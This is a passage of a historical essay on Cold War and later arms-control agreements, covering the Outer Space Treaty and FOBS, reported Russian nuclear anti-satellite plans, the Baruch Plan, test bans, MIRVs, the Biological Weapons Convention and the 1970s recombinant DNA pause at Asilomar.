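### What it leaves open

The treaty does not stop a state from firing a nuclear missile through space. An intercontinental missile leaves the atmosphere but falls back to its target without entering orbit, so the superpowers kept the weapons their nuclear strategies depended on. The treaty also does not forbid a state from developing an orbital nuclear weapon and keeping it on the ground.

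On the usual reading, the treaty also allows conventional weapons in orbit. The negotiating record supports this reading, although some analysts argue that the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes rule out all weapons in space. Delegates from India, Japan, Brazil and other countries asked why the "peaceful purposes" rule covered celestial bodies and not the space between them, but the text did not change. Both superpowers had already launched military satellites, and a rule against them would have reopened arguments that belonged to the disarmament talks. The Soviet delegate said the question would have to wait until after the treaty.

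In September 2026 the United States confirmed for the first time that it had offensive weapons in space, after putting one into orbit, according to *Rusland afviser planer om atombevæbnet satellit i rummet* (Jyllands-Posten, 2026). Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not forbid the weapon if it is conventional.

### Why Washington accepted a ban it could not fully check

A binding treaty again raised the question of verification, on which American officials disagreed. In September 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty but warned that the United States could not verify whether weapons of mass destruction were in orbit. The Space Review suggests that they may partly have hoped to strengthen the case for new equipment, such as the Air Force's planned crewed military space station. But a memo prepared in February 1967 for questions from Congress largely supported their technical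 point. The United States was very confident of detecting any launch and could easily track satellites in low orbit, but it could not reliably tell which of them carried a nuclear weapon, and a well-disguised weapon might be impossible to identify.

Officials considered sending astronauts to inspect satellites. Crews in the Gemini programme had shown that one spacecraft could meet another in orbit, and the Defense Department thought its planned station might make inspection trips. NASA was less keen and listed many difficulties, including the possibility that a satellite's owner had booby-trapped it.

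The administration decided that it did not need to find every bomb. A memo of December 1966 argued that "a single weapon in space would not upset" the strategic balance. Bombs in orbit would be useful only in large numbers and with a great deal of support, which a government could hardly hide. The United States only had to notice such a programme early enough to respond before the other side gained an advantage.

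The more disguised bombs a country put in orbit, the harder it would be to hide them all. If American sensors and spies had only a 5 per cent chance of exposing any one bomb, each would have a 95 per cent chance of escaping notice, but the chance that all of 100 bombs would escape is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. This assumes that each bomb has a separate chance of discovery, which makes detection look easier than it might be, since one good disguise might work for all of them. But a programme of that size would also leave traces at factories and launch sites.

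The United States did not want inspectors either. Its negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement, presumably to protect the secrets of its military satellites.

American lawyers also argued that the treaty did not prohibit close visual inspection in orbit, provided it caused no harmful interference with peaceful activities. In their view, a state with strong reason to believe that a satellite carried a forbidden weapon could challenge the owner and, if doubts remained, take steps to protect itself. Acting on this argument against another nuclear power would have been dangerous.

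### The Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system

On 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the treaty took effect, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union had been testing a weapon that came close to breaking it. The fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) used a modified R-36 missile designed to carry a warhead of two to three megatons. American early-warning radars were set up to detect missiles coming over the Arctic on a high arc. A FOBS warhead would instead take a low orbital path across the southern hemisphere and approach the United States from the south. A retrorocket would slow it before it completed an orbit, so that it fell on its target.

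McNamara said the tests did not violate the treaty because the vehicles had carried no nuclear warhead and had come down before completing an orbit, and because the treaty did not prohibit developing weapons.

The first reason was enough to clear the tests, although it depended on knowing what the payload contained. The second was much more doubtful, because Article IV refers to placing a weapon in orbit and does not mention completing a circuit. State Department officials, whom McNamara had not told in advance, made this objection internally, and the *Washington Post* reported the disagreement within two days. Some members of Congress called the tests a breach and questioned Moscow's commitment to the treaty. Allied governments privately raised concerns.

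The White House view prevailed, and the State Department went further than McNamara had. It told the American mission at NATO that even a test with a nuclear warhead would not have violated the treaty, because a "true" orbital system would keep weapons in orbit more permanently. The Space Review attributes this reading more to politics than to the treaty's wording, since Johnson needed Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mattered far more to him.

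The decision was more defensible than its motive suggests. In peacetime a FOBS missile stays on the ground like any other missile, and a government would launch one with a live warhead only in a nuclear war, when breaching the treaty would hardly matter. The Johnson administration applied the same distinction to American weapons. In June 1967, after the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon planned to put nuclear-armed anti-missile weapons in orbit, the State Department concluded internally that such a system would violate the treaty, because it would station the weapons in space permanently and nobody could tell a defensive one from an offensive one.

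The lenient reading of the Outer Space Treaty seems to have lasted. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a new missile, the Sarmat, with an animation of a warhead travelling the long way round the Earth. The State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not mention the Outer Space Treaty.

### What the ban cost

Orbital bombs were in several ways poor weapons, so both superpowers probably gave up little by banning them. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, while the planet turns more than 20 degrees beneath it, so it comes within reach of a given target only a few times a day. A government would need many such bombs to always have one ready to strike. A bomb in a higher orbit would take a long time to come down, as American officials noted in 1967. A missile in a silo can reach its target in about half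 an hour at any time of day, and its owner can guard and repair it.

This largely explains why the agreement was possible with so little verification. A government gains little by secretly deploying an inferior weapon, so its rival needs less proof that it has not done so. The dispute over FOBS supports this explanation, since both governments settled on a reading that allowed the one orbital weapon Moscow was actually developing.

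But the ban did take a military option away from the United States. The Joint Chiefs had tried to get an exception for orbital anti-missile weapons into the 1963 statement, and the press report of 1967 suggests that the Pentagon was still interested. Article IV closed off that option by explicitly naming nuclear weapons. Orbital bombs had also been judged inferior only for attacking targets on the ground. Starfish Prime had already shown in 1962 that a nuclear explosion in space could disable satellites, though few were in orbit at the time.

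### Russia's alleged anti-satellite weapon

About 15,800 working satellites now orbit the Earth, according to a European Space Agency estimate that Cotterell cites, and armies depend on many of them. A nuclear weapon in orbit is therefore more useful than it was in 1967, at least to a state that relies less on satellites than its enemy does. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), a Foreign Policy Research Institute report on Russian thinking about anti-satellite warfare, says that Soviet and Russian planners have long treated destroying American satellites as part of a wider nuclear war.

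The US Defense Intelligence Agency publicly assessed in 2024 that Russia was developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear device. American officials say it could destroy whole networks such as Starlink, which Ukrainian troops use for internet access, according to *NATO believes Russia is ready to launch nuclear-armed satellite, German media say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Russia denied developing such a weapon. In April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the ban in Article IV.

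The allegations became more specific in the autumn of 2026. In October the Defense Intelligence Agency published a new edition of *Challenges to Security in Space*, its report on foreign threats to American satellites. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) quotes a warning that such a weapon could cause the sudden loss or degradation of "thousands of satellites". On 23 November two German broadcasters and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. Russia had supposedly assembled it several years earlier and was keeping it near Moscow. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes Sputnik-S as an operational version of Kosmos-2553, an earlier satellite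 reportedly meant to test the effects of radiation.

The public evidence is thin. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the reports contained too many anonymous and "possible" claims to take seriously, and the Russian embassy in Berlin said that Russia strictly observes the 1967 treaty. German officials would neither confirm nor deny the details, but a government spokesman said that Berlin took the reports "very seriously" (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, told Cole that he did not think there was evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit. The Western assessments may also rest on the same intelligence, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. There is no public evidence that any country has put a nuclear weapon in orbit, and developing one on the ground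 would not breach the treaty.

If the allegations are true, the American reasoning of 1966 no longer holds. Johnson's officials assumed that one bomb in orbit would make little difference and that a dangerous number would be impossible to hide. But a single anti-satellite weapon could do enormous damage, so other governments would now have to identify one particular payload, which those officials thought they might be unable to do. Governments would see the launch, but no agreement, including the Outer Space Treaty, sets out a procedure for establishing what was on board.

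Three research organisations that have held expert talks on verification concluded in November 2026 that it is "feasible" but difficult, and that progress may be slow. According to Cotterell, their options include joint tests of ways to detect a nuclear weapon in orbit, an agreed way of handling disputed evidence, and invitations to inspect payloads before launch. These inspections would be a voluntary version of those Eisenhower proposed in 1960 and Moscow refused in 1963.

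Cotterell suggests that the United States, Russia and China could discuss verification in the dialogue on nuclear risks that their presidents announced in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days before the German reports. The text published by Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers the dialogue in one sentence and does not mention space.

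## Arms agreements that failed or were broken, 1946 to 1992

The superpowers gave up little by banning weapons in Antarctica and nuclear bombs in orbit, but two successes can't establish that this is why they agreed. If talks about equally small concessions had usually failed, or if rivals had often given up weapons they prized, the size of the concession would explain very little. For this reason, McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, compared a success in Cold War nuclear diplomacy with one immediate failure and one agreement that later collapsed. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also studied both successes and failures, and think a weapon's military value is the biggest factor in whether states want to limit it.

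The Baruch Plan of 1946 never became an agreement, and the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 collapsed after nearly three years. The missile agreements of 1972 held but left out the most important new weapon of the time. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was working on its first. The previous December Stalin had agreed to a United Nations commission on controlling atomic energy. To prepare for it, a State Department committee and its advisers produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report, written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They assumed that inspectors alone could not police national nuclear industries, because the first steps in making reactor fuel and bomb material are the same. They therefore proposed an international authority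 that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the authority would have spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory.

The American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, explains that cheating would be easier to spot if only the authority could lawfully do dangerous nuclear work. Inspectors who found anyone else doing it would not need to work out what the material was for. Baruch left more of the mining to private industry and added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He argued that punishment had to be fast because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have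 a bomb within a year.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal five days later. The table draws on Zaidi and Dafoe and on a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the authority and survey uranium supplies | Ban making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposed of once controls were working | Destroyed within three months |
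| Checking | The authority runs dangerous plants and inspects the rest | A committee works out methods |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

The dispute over whether inspection or disarmament should come first was the hardest to settle, because either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits and plants while the United States went on making bombs. If the United States then abandoned the process, it would keep its weapons and what it had learned. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that the plan required them to show both at once. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its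 own.

The veto probably mattered less, although it drew more attention. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would be the threat of war, whatever the voting rules.

Soviet documents suggest that Moscow was willing to accept some inspection, at least on paper. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But these bodies were to sit within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. A Soviet scientific adviser had also just warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose all verification, so the offer may have been meant mainly to improve appearances. At the end of December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet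 Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented it from going further.

American officials felt little urgency. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to use it. Many policymakers expected the American monopoly to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

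Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any inspection system could have satisfied Washington without seeming to Moscow like preparation for an attack. They can imagine the plan succeeding only in very different circumstances, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong.

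Oppenheimer put more of the blame on the United States. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes him calling the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and adds that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the original report. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, the US government did not consider concessions on the plan's main structure. The date of Stalin's crash programme makes the pessimistic view more likely, but the United States never made an offer that would have seriously tested his intentions.

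### The test moratorium and the partial ban, 1958 to 1963

Each nuclear explosion in the open air released radioactive fallout that nobody could recover. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 of them between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). It cites a later American government study that tentatively linked 1950s fallout to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

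On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did too. Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating, so scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year while the three powers negotiated a permanent ban.

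The resulting moratorium consisted of parallel promises, with no monitoring posts or inspectors. Each government checked the others' compliance with its own instruments. The American promise formally ran out at the end of 1959, according to the National Academies, but none of the three governments resumed testing until 1961. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

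The negotiators meanwhile argued about underground tests. Instruments could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, write that the Soviet side wanted to agree on the treaty first and its verification afterwards, much as Gromyko had in 1946. Erroneous American data then suggested that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about telling the two apart, which strengthened the opponents of a ban. The Soviets also had some reason to suspect inspectors, since Eisenhower hoped that inspection would help open up Soviet society.

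By the spring of 1960 the two sides were close to a treaty that would ban all nuclear tests except small underground ones, and put those under a further moratorium. They still had to settle how many inspections to allow and how long the moratorium would last. Eisenhower and Khrushchev might have done so at a summit in Paris, but it collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

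The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that it would resume nuclear testing, and it set off the first bomb two days later. Khrushchev had been under pressure from his generals, as Kennedy was from the Pentagon. On 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume (Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*). That October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers had presumably been preparing during the moratorium, which did not forbid it.

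Talks on a complete ban continued, mostly about the number of inspections. In August 1960 the United States had suggested 20 a year and the Soviet Union three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961 and then, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, proposed two or three. The United States lowered its figure to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was prepared to consider six or five. But in July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would not accept even one inspection, because it would help spies.

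Khrushchev had by then accepted an older Western idea to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allow them underground. Governments could detect explosions in those three places from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The negotiators finished it in ten days and signed it on 5 August 1963. It ended most fallout, although France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did much less to slow the arms race. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only after Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests.

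Historians and campaigners still disagree about whether a complete test ban was possible in 1963. Science for Peace (1984), a Canadian disarmament group, treated it as a lost opportunity that needed only a little more political courage. By its account, the sides were only four inspections apart, at three and seven, but hardliners stopped both leaders from compromising.

But the two sides were further apart than the numbers suggest. They had not agreed how inspectors would work, and the Joint Chiefs could probably have defeated a complete ban in the Senate. In his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, Khrushchev gives a different reason for refusing, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". If that was the real reason, haggling over numbers would not have helped. The best evidence against this is Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections, but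 the Americans never found out what conditions would have come with it.

### Multiple warheads, 1968 to 1972

Underground testing allowed weapons designers to keep making warheads smaller. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* argues that an early, complete test ban could have prevented the development of warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. By the late 1960s American engineers had such warheads and a way to aim each one at a different target, using what are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs.

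MIRVs made striking first more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles to target every silo, twice as many as it has. With three warheads per missile, it would need 667 and have 333 left. Each side then has a reason to fire before its own missiles are destroyed.

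A ban on MIRVs had to come before either side had finished testing them. Radars and ships could follow a test flight and watch the warheads separate, so a ban on flight tests would have been fairly easy to check from outside. After successful tests, a government could put MIRVs on its missiles and nobody could be sure how many warheads each one carried. Satellites could count silos but could not look inside a missile's nose cone.

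The United States first flew both of its MIRV missiles on 16 August 1968. The American and Soviet governments were about to announce talks on strategic arms, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia a few days later delayed the talks until November 1969. During that delay Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, campaigned for both countries to suspend MIRV tests. Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency and chief negotiator at the talks, pressed for the same suspension inside the Nixon administration. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a broader resolution calling on both countries to stop deploying new strategic weapons.

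The administration continued testing. The Pentagon wanted MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and to cover more targets without building more missiles, and it was reluctant to give up a lead of several years. That same month the American delegation proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but the ban required on-site inspection, which Moscow had refused for more than a decade. The Soviet delegation proposed a ban on producing and deploying them, but not on testing. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and the United States could not have verified compliance by satellite. Neither side accepted the other's offer, and the first American MIRV missiles went into service in June.

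The strategic arms agreements of May 1972 limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers for five years, but did not limit warheads. The United States accepted fewer land-based launchers than the Soviet Union, 1,054 against 1,618, partly because its missiles could carry more warheads. The following year, the Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a different target, and its larger missiles could carry more of them. Henry Kissinger, who directed the American negotiations as Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs in 1969 and 1970.

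Participants later disagreed about whether there had been a real chance to ban MIRVs. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation who became a historian of the period, argued that Washington had attached conditions it knew Moscow would reject and had never seriously explored a ban. In his memoirs, Kissinger put more weight on Moscow's lack of interest in a ban that would have left it without a weapon the Americans had already tested. These accounts can both be true. A test ban would have been fairest before August 1968, when neither country had flown a MIRV, but the arms talks had not yet begun. By the time they did, a test ban would have preserved an American lead.

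### The Biological Weapons Convention and Biopreparat, 1972 to 1992

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States began destroying its stocks without waiting for the Soviet Union. American officials thought the weapons were unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear arms. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Its members promise never to develop, make or keep germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification.

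The convention has no inspectors. Members that suspect a violation may consult one another or complain to the Security Council, which can investigate, but the Soviet Union and the other permanent members could veto any action against themselves. Negotiators dropped an early British proposal for UN investigations of alleged biological attacks. Western governments accepted the weak text partly because they thought biological weapons had little military use. Inspection would also have been difficult, since a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines has much the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons.

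The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme for decades, and it expanded the programme just as it joined the ban on such weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, persuaded the leadership that the new genetics could produce better weapons. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg.

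The first strong sign that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the site was a weapons plant, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Nobody could settle the question without a right to inspect the site.

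Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a Soviet biological weapons programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. Under pressure from London and Washington, the Soviet Union let British and American experts visit several sites in January 1991, though their hosts concealed as much as they could. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention and ordered it to stop. That September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on further visits, but these ended within a few years. Foreign inspectors have never visited Russia's main military biological sites.

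Historians disagree about why Moscow cheated, and the reason bears on whether a better treaty was possible. One explanation is that Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that Soviet experts had dismissed Nixon's announcement as a trick. He changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. Garthoff has argued that US intelligence deepened this suspicion by feeding Moscow false reports of secret American weapons work. If distrust was the main cause, a treaty with inspections might have removed it.

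The other explanation is that Soviet generals and scientists wanted the weapons whatever the United States did. If so, reassurance alone would not have stopped them, as in the earlier two-state example when the prize was large enough. The timing supports this explanation, because Soviet leaders approved a costly expansion while their diplomats were completing the ban. They had also refused foreign inspectors for nuclear tests for years. A treaty with inspections might have reassured Soviet scientists like Alibek, but their government seems unlikely to have signed one in 1972.

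## The pause on recombinant DNA experiments, 1973 to 1982

In the early 1970s, while the Soviet government was secretly trying to make better weapons with the new genetics, some Western biologists began to worry that they might create something dangerous by accident. In July 1974 eleven of them asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The pause had no treaty, inspectors or penalties behind it, but no one is known to have broken it. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California recommended replacing most of the pause with safety rules. The dangers later turned out to be much smaller than many had feared.

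### The technique and the feared harm

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. The method that made this easy uses a bacterial enzyme, EcoRI, which cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. Each cut leaves "sticky ends" that pair with the ends of any other DNA cut by the same enzyme, and another enzyme seals the join. A researcher can insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium's descendants inherit the gene.

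Biologists usually worked with *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which also lives in the human gut. The appeal *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) warned that *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A new gene might therefore spread among people, animals and plants. Biologists worried most about gut bacteria that carried genes from tumour viruses, and about disease-causing bacteria that had become resistant to antibiotics. Nobody could have recalled such bacteria once they had spread. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, wrote that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

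### From a dropped experiment to the Berg letter

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*. When she described the plan on a summer course, the instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues and suspended the work that winter.

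*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Berg's laboratory lost the lead to its neighbours because it alone had exercised this restraint. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague discovered the sticky ends that EcoRI leaves. She used them to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid, but sterilised the product instead of putting it into bacteria. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) then used the method on bacterial plasmids, and by March 1973 they had grown recombinant DNA in *E. coli*.

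Boyer announced the result that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private research meeting. Another participant said that "now we can put together any DNAs we want to". The organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the hazards. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that those present agreed to ask the US National Academy of Sciences for an expert study, though fewer wanted to publish the request. The request appeared in *Science* in September.

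The academy asked Berg to lead the study. By then Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had copied frog DNA in bacteria, and other laboratories were asking for plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up, and that Berg was "really shocked". His committee met in April 1974. Two members were ready to call for a broad moratorium, but others felt any moratorium would infringe scientists' right to design their own research.

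The committee's appeal, usually called the Berg letter, appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Cohen and Boyer also signed it. It asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, in combinations that did not already exist in nature.
- **Type 2:** linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

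The letter was more lenient about joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It advised scientists to weigh such plans carefully, because animal DNA often contains sequences also found in tumour viruses, but it did not ask them to stop. This exception covered a large part of the field, including the frog experiment. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the committee kept its list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

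The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year and for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, to set up an advisory committee. It acknowledged that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

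In Britain the Medical Research Council, a public funder, effectively banned the listed experiments. The British public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people.

### The Asilomar conference

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. A photograph at the National Library of Medicine shows the head of the Soviet delegation, A. A. Bayev, and the Science History Institute's *Color transparency of Vladimir Engelgardt* shows another Soviet biochemist. Nobody came from China. *Biosafety as Political Discourse and Diplomatic Symbol*, a paper for a historians' meeting in July 2026, observes that histories of the episode have treated it as a Western affair.

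David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technique. Berg later explained that the participants had no control over germ warfare and that it seemed better to concentrate on the immediate problem. One working group still called for a treaty against military applications. Governments had already signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so the question may have seemed settled. According to Cobb, however, members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. Their attendance is therefore poor evidence that the Soviet state accepted any restraint.

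The scientists argued fiercely about the risks, which nobody could measure. Berg recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested giving each kind of experiment its own risk estimate and matching precautions. Participants no longer had to choose between keeping the whole pause and dropping it. Brenner also suggested breeding bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside a laboratory.

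Lawyers spoke on the third evening. The programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists talks on scientists' responsibilities, legal liability and how to turn guidelines into lasting institutions. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained that scientists and universities might be liable to people harmed by an experiment, and that the US Department of Labor could regulate laboratories as workplaces. Grace reports that many participants thought his talk frightened the audience into producing recommendations the next day.

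The organisers drafted a statement that night. They could have issued it in their own name and preferred to, because they expected the conference to disagree. But Brenner called for votes, and the participants approved the recommendations by a large majority. Grace names three opponents, Cohen, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter but changed his mind. The organisers edited the text again after the votes, and some participants resented the changes.

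Cohen later said opponents had been afraid to speak, and Boyer called the conference a "nightmare". If they were right, there was less agreement than the vote suggested. Social pressure didn't silence everyone, though it may have affected younger scientists more than Watson and Lederberg, who both had Nobel Prizes.

### Matching experiments to containment

The final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most work go ahead, with precautions in proportion to the estimated risk. These precautions combined physical containment, such as sealed rooms, with biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to spread outside the laboratory.

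| Level | Typical experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the host more harmful | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Safer strains as they become available |
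| Moderate | Combinations that might well cause disease or disrupt nature | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps microbes inside | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Combinations that could do severe harm | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste | Rigorously tested strains that grow only in the laboratory |

The statement still deferred some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

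Suppose a laboratory in 1975 wanted to do the experiment that Mertz had dropped, putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*. For a small-scale experiment, the statement's rules for animal viruses required moderate physical containment, as well as bacteria and plasmids shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. Biologists were still developing these, so the experiment would have to wait. But if the researchers could purify a piece of the virus and show that it did not turn cells cancerous, they could start immediately with existing plasmids in a moderate-containment laboratory, and move to a low-containment one when safer strains became available.

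Morrow's frog experiment would have needed only low containment. The conference judged that DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely to contain viruses dangerous to people. Under the scheme, scientists could make a restricted experiment permissible by learning more about the DNA or by building a safer host.

### The 1976 guidelines and their relaxation

The NIH advisory committee began turning the statement into detailed rules immediately after the conference. Many biologists thought its summer 1975 draft was too lax, and 48 signed a protest. The committee tightened the rules that December, and the NIH issued them in mid-1976. The rules graded the weakened bacteria and plasmids into three safety classes.

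The NIH's guidelines bound only its own staff and the scientists it funded, because it had no legal power to regulate other laboratories. It relied on university committees to check compliance. Companies could ignore the guidelines but mostly followed them, and the Food and Drug Administration later made compliance a condition for approving products made with recombinant DNA. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held public hearings and adopted additional rules in 1977.

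Scientists reviewed the evidence at a series of workshops in 1977 and 1978 and concluded that the worst fears would not come true. They were reassured partly by the unexpected discovery that animal genes contain stretches of DNA which cells must edit out before they can use the gene. Bacteria seemed to lack the machinery to do this, so they were unlikely to make animal proteins by accident. The NIH began relaxing its rules on animal DNA in late 1978. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria, and in 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

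### Compliance and the reasons for it

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that scientists universally observed the moratorium, despite many protests, and Grace agrees. But nobody inspected laboratories, and Grace's main source is Berg, who led the campaign for the pause. The evidence supports the narrower claim that no violation became known in a field where people knew one another's work, and it shows almost nothing about secret Soviet laboratories.

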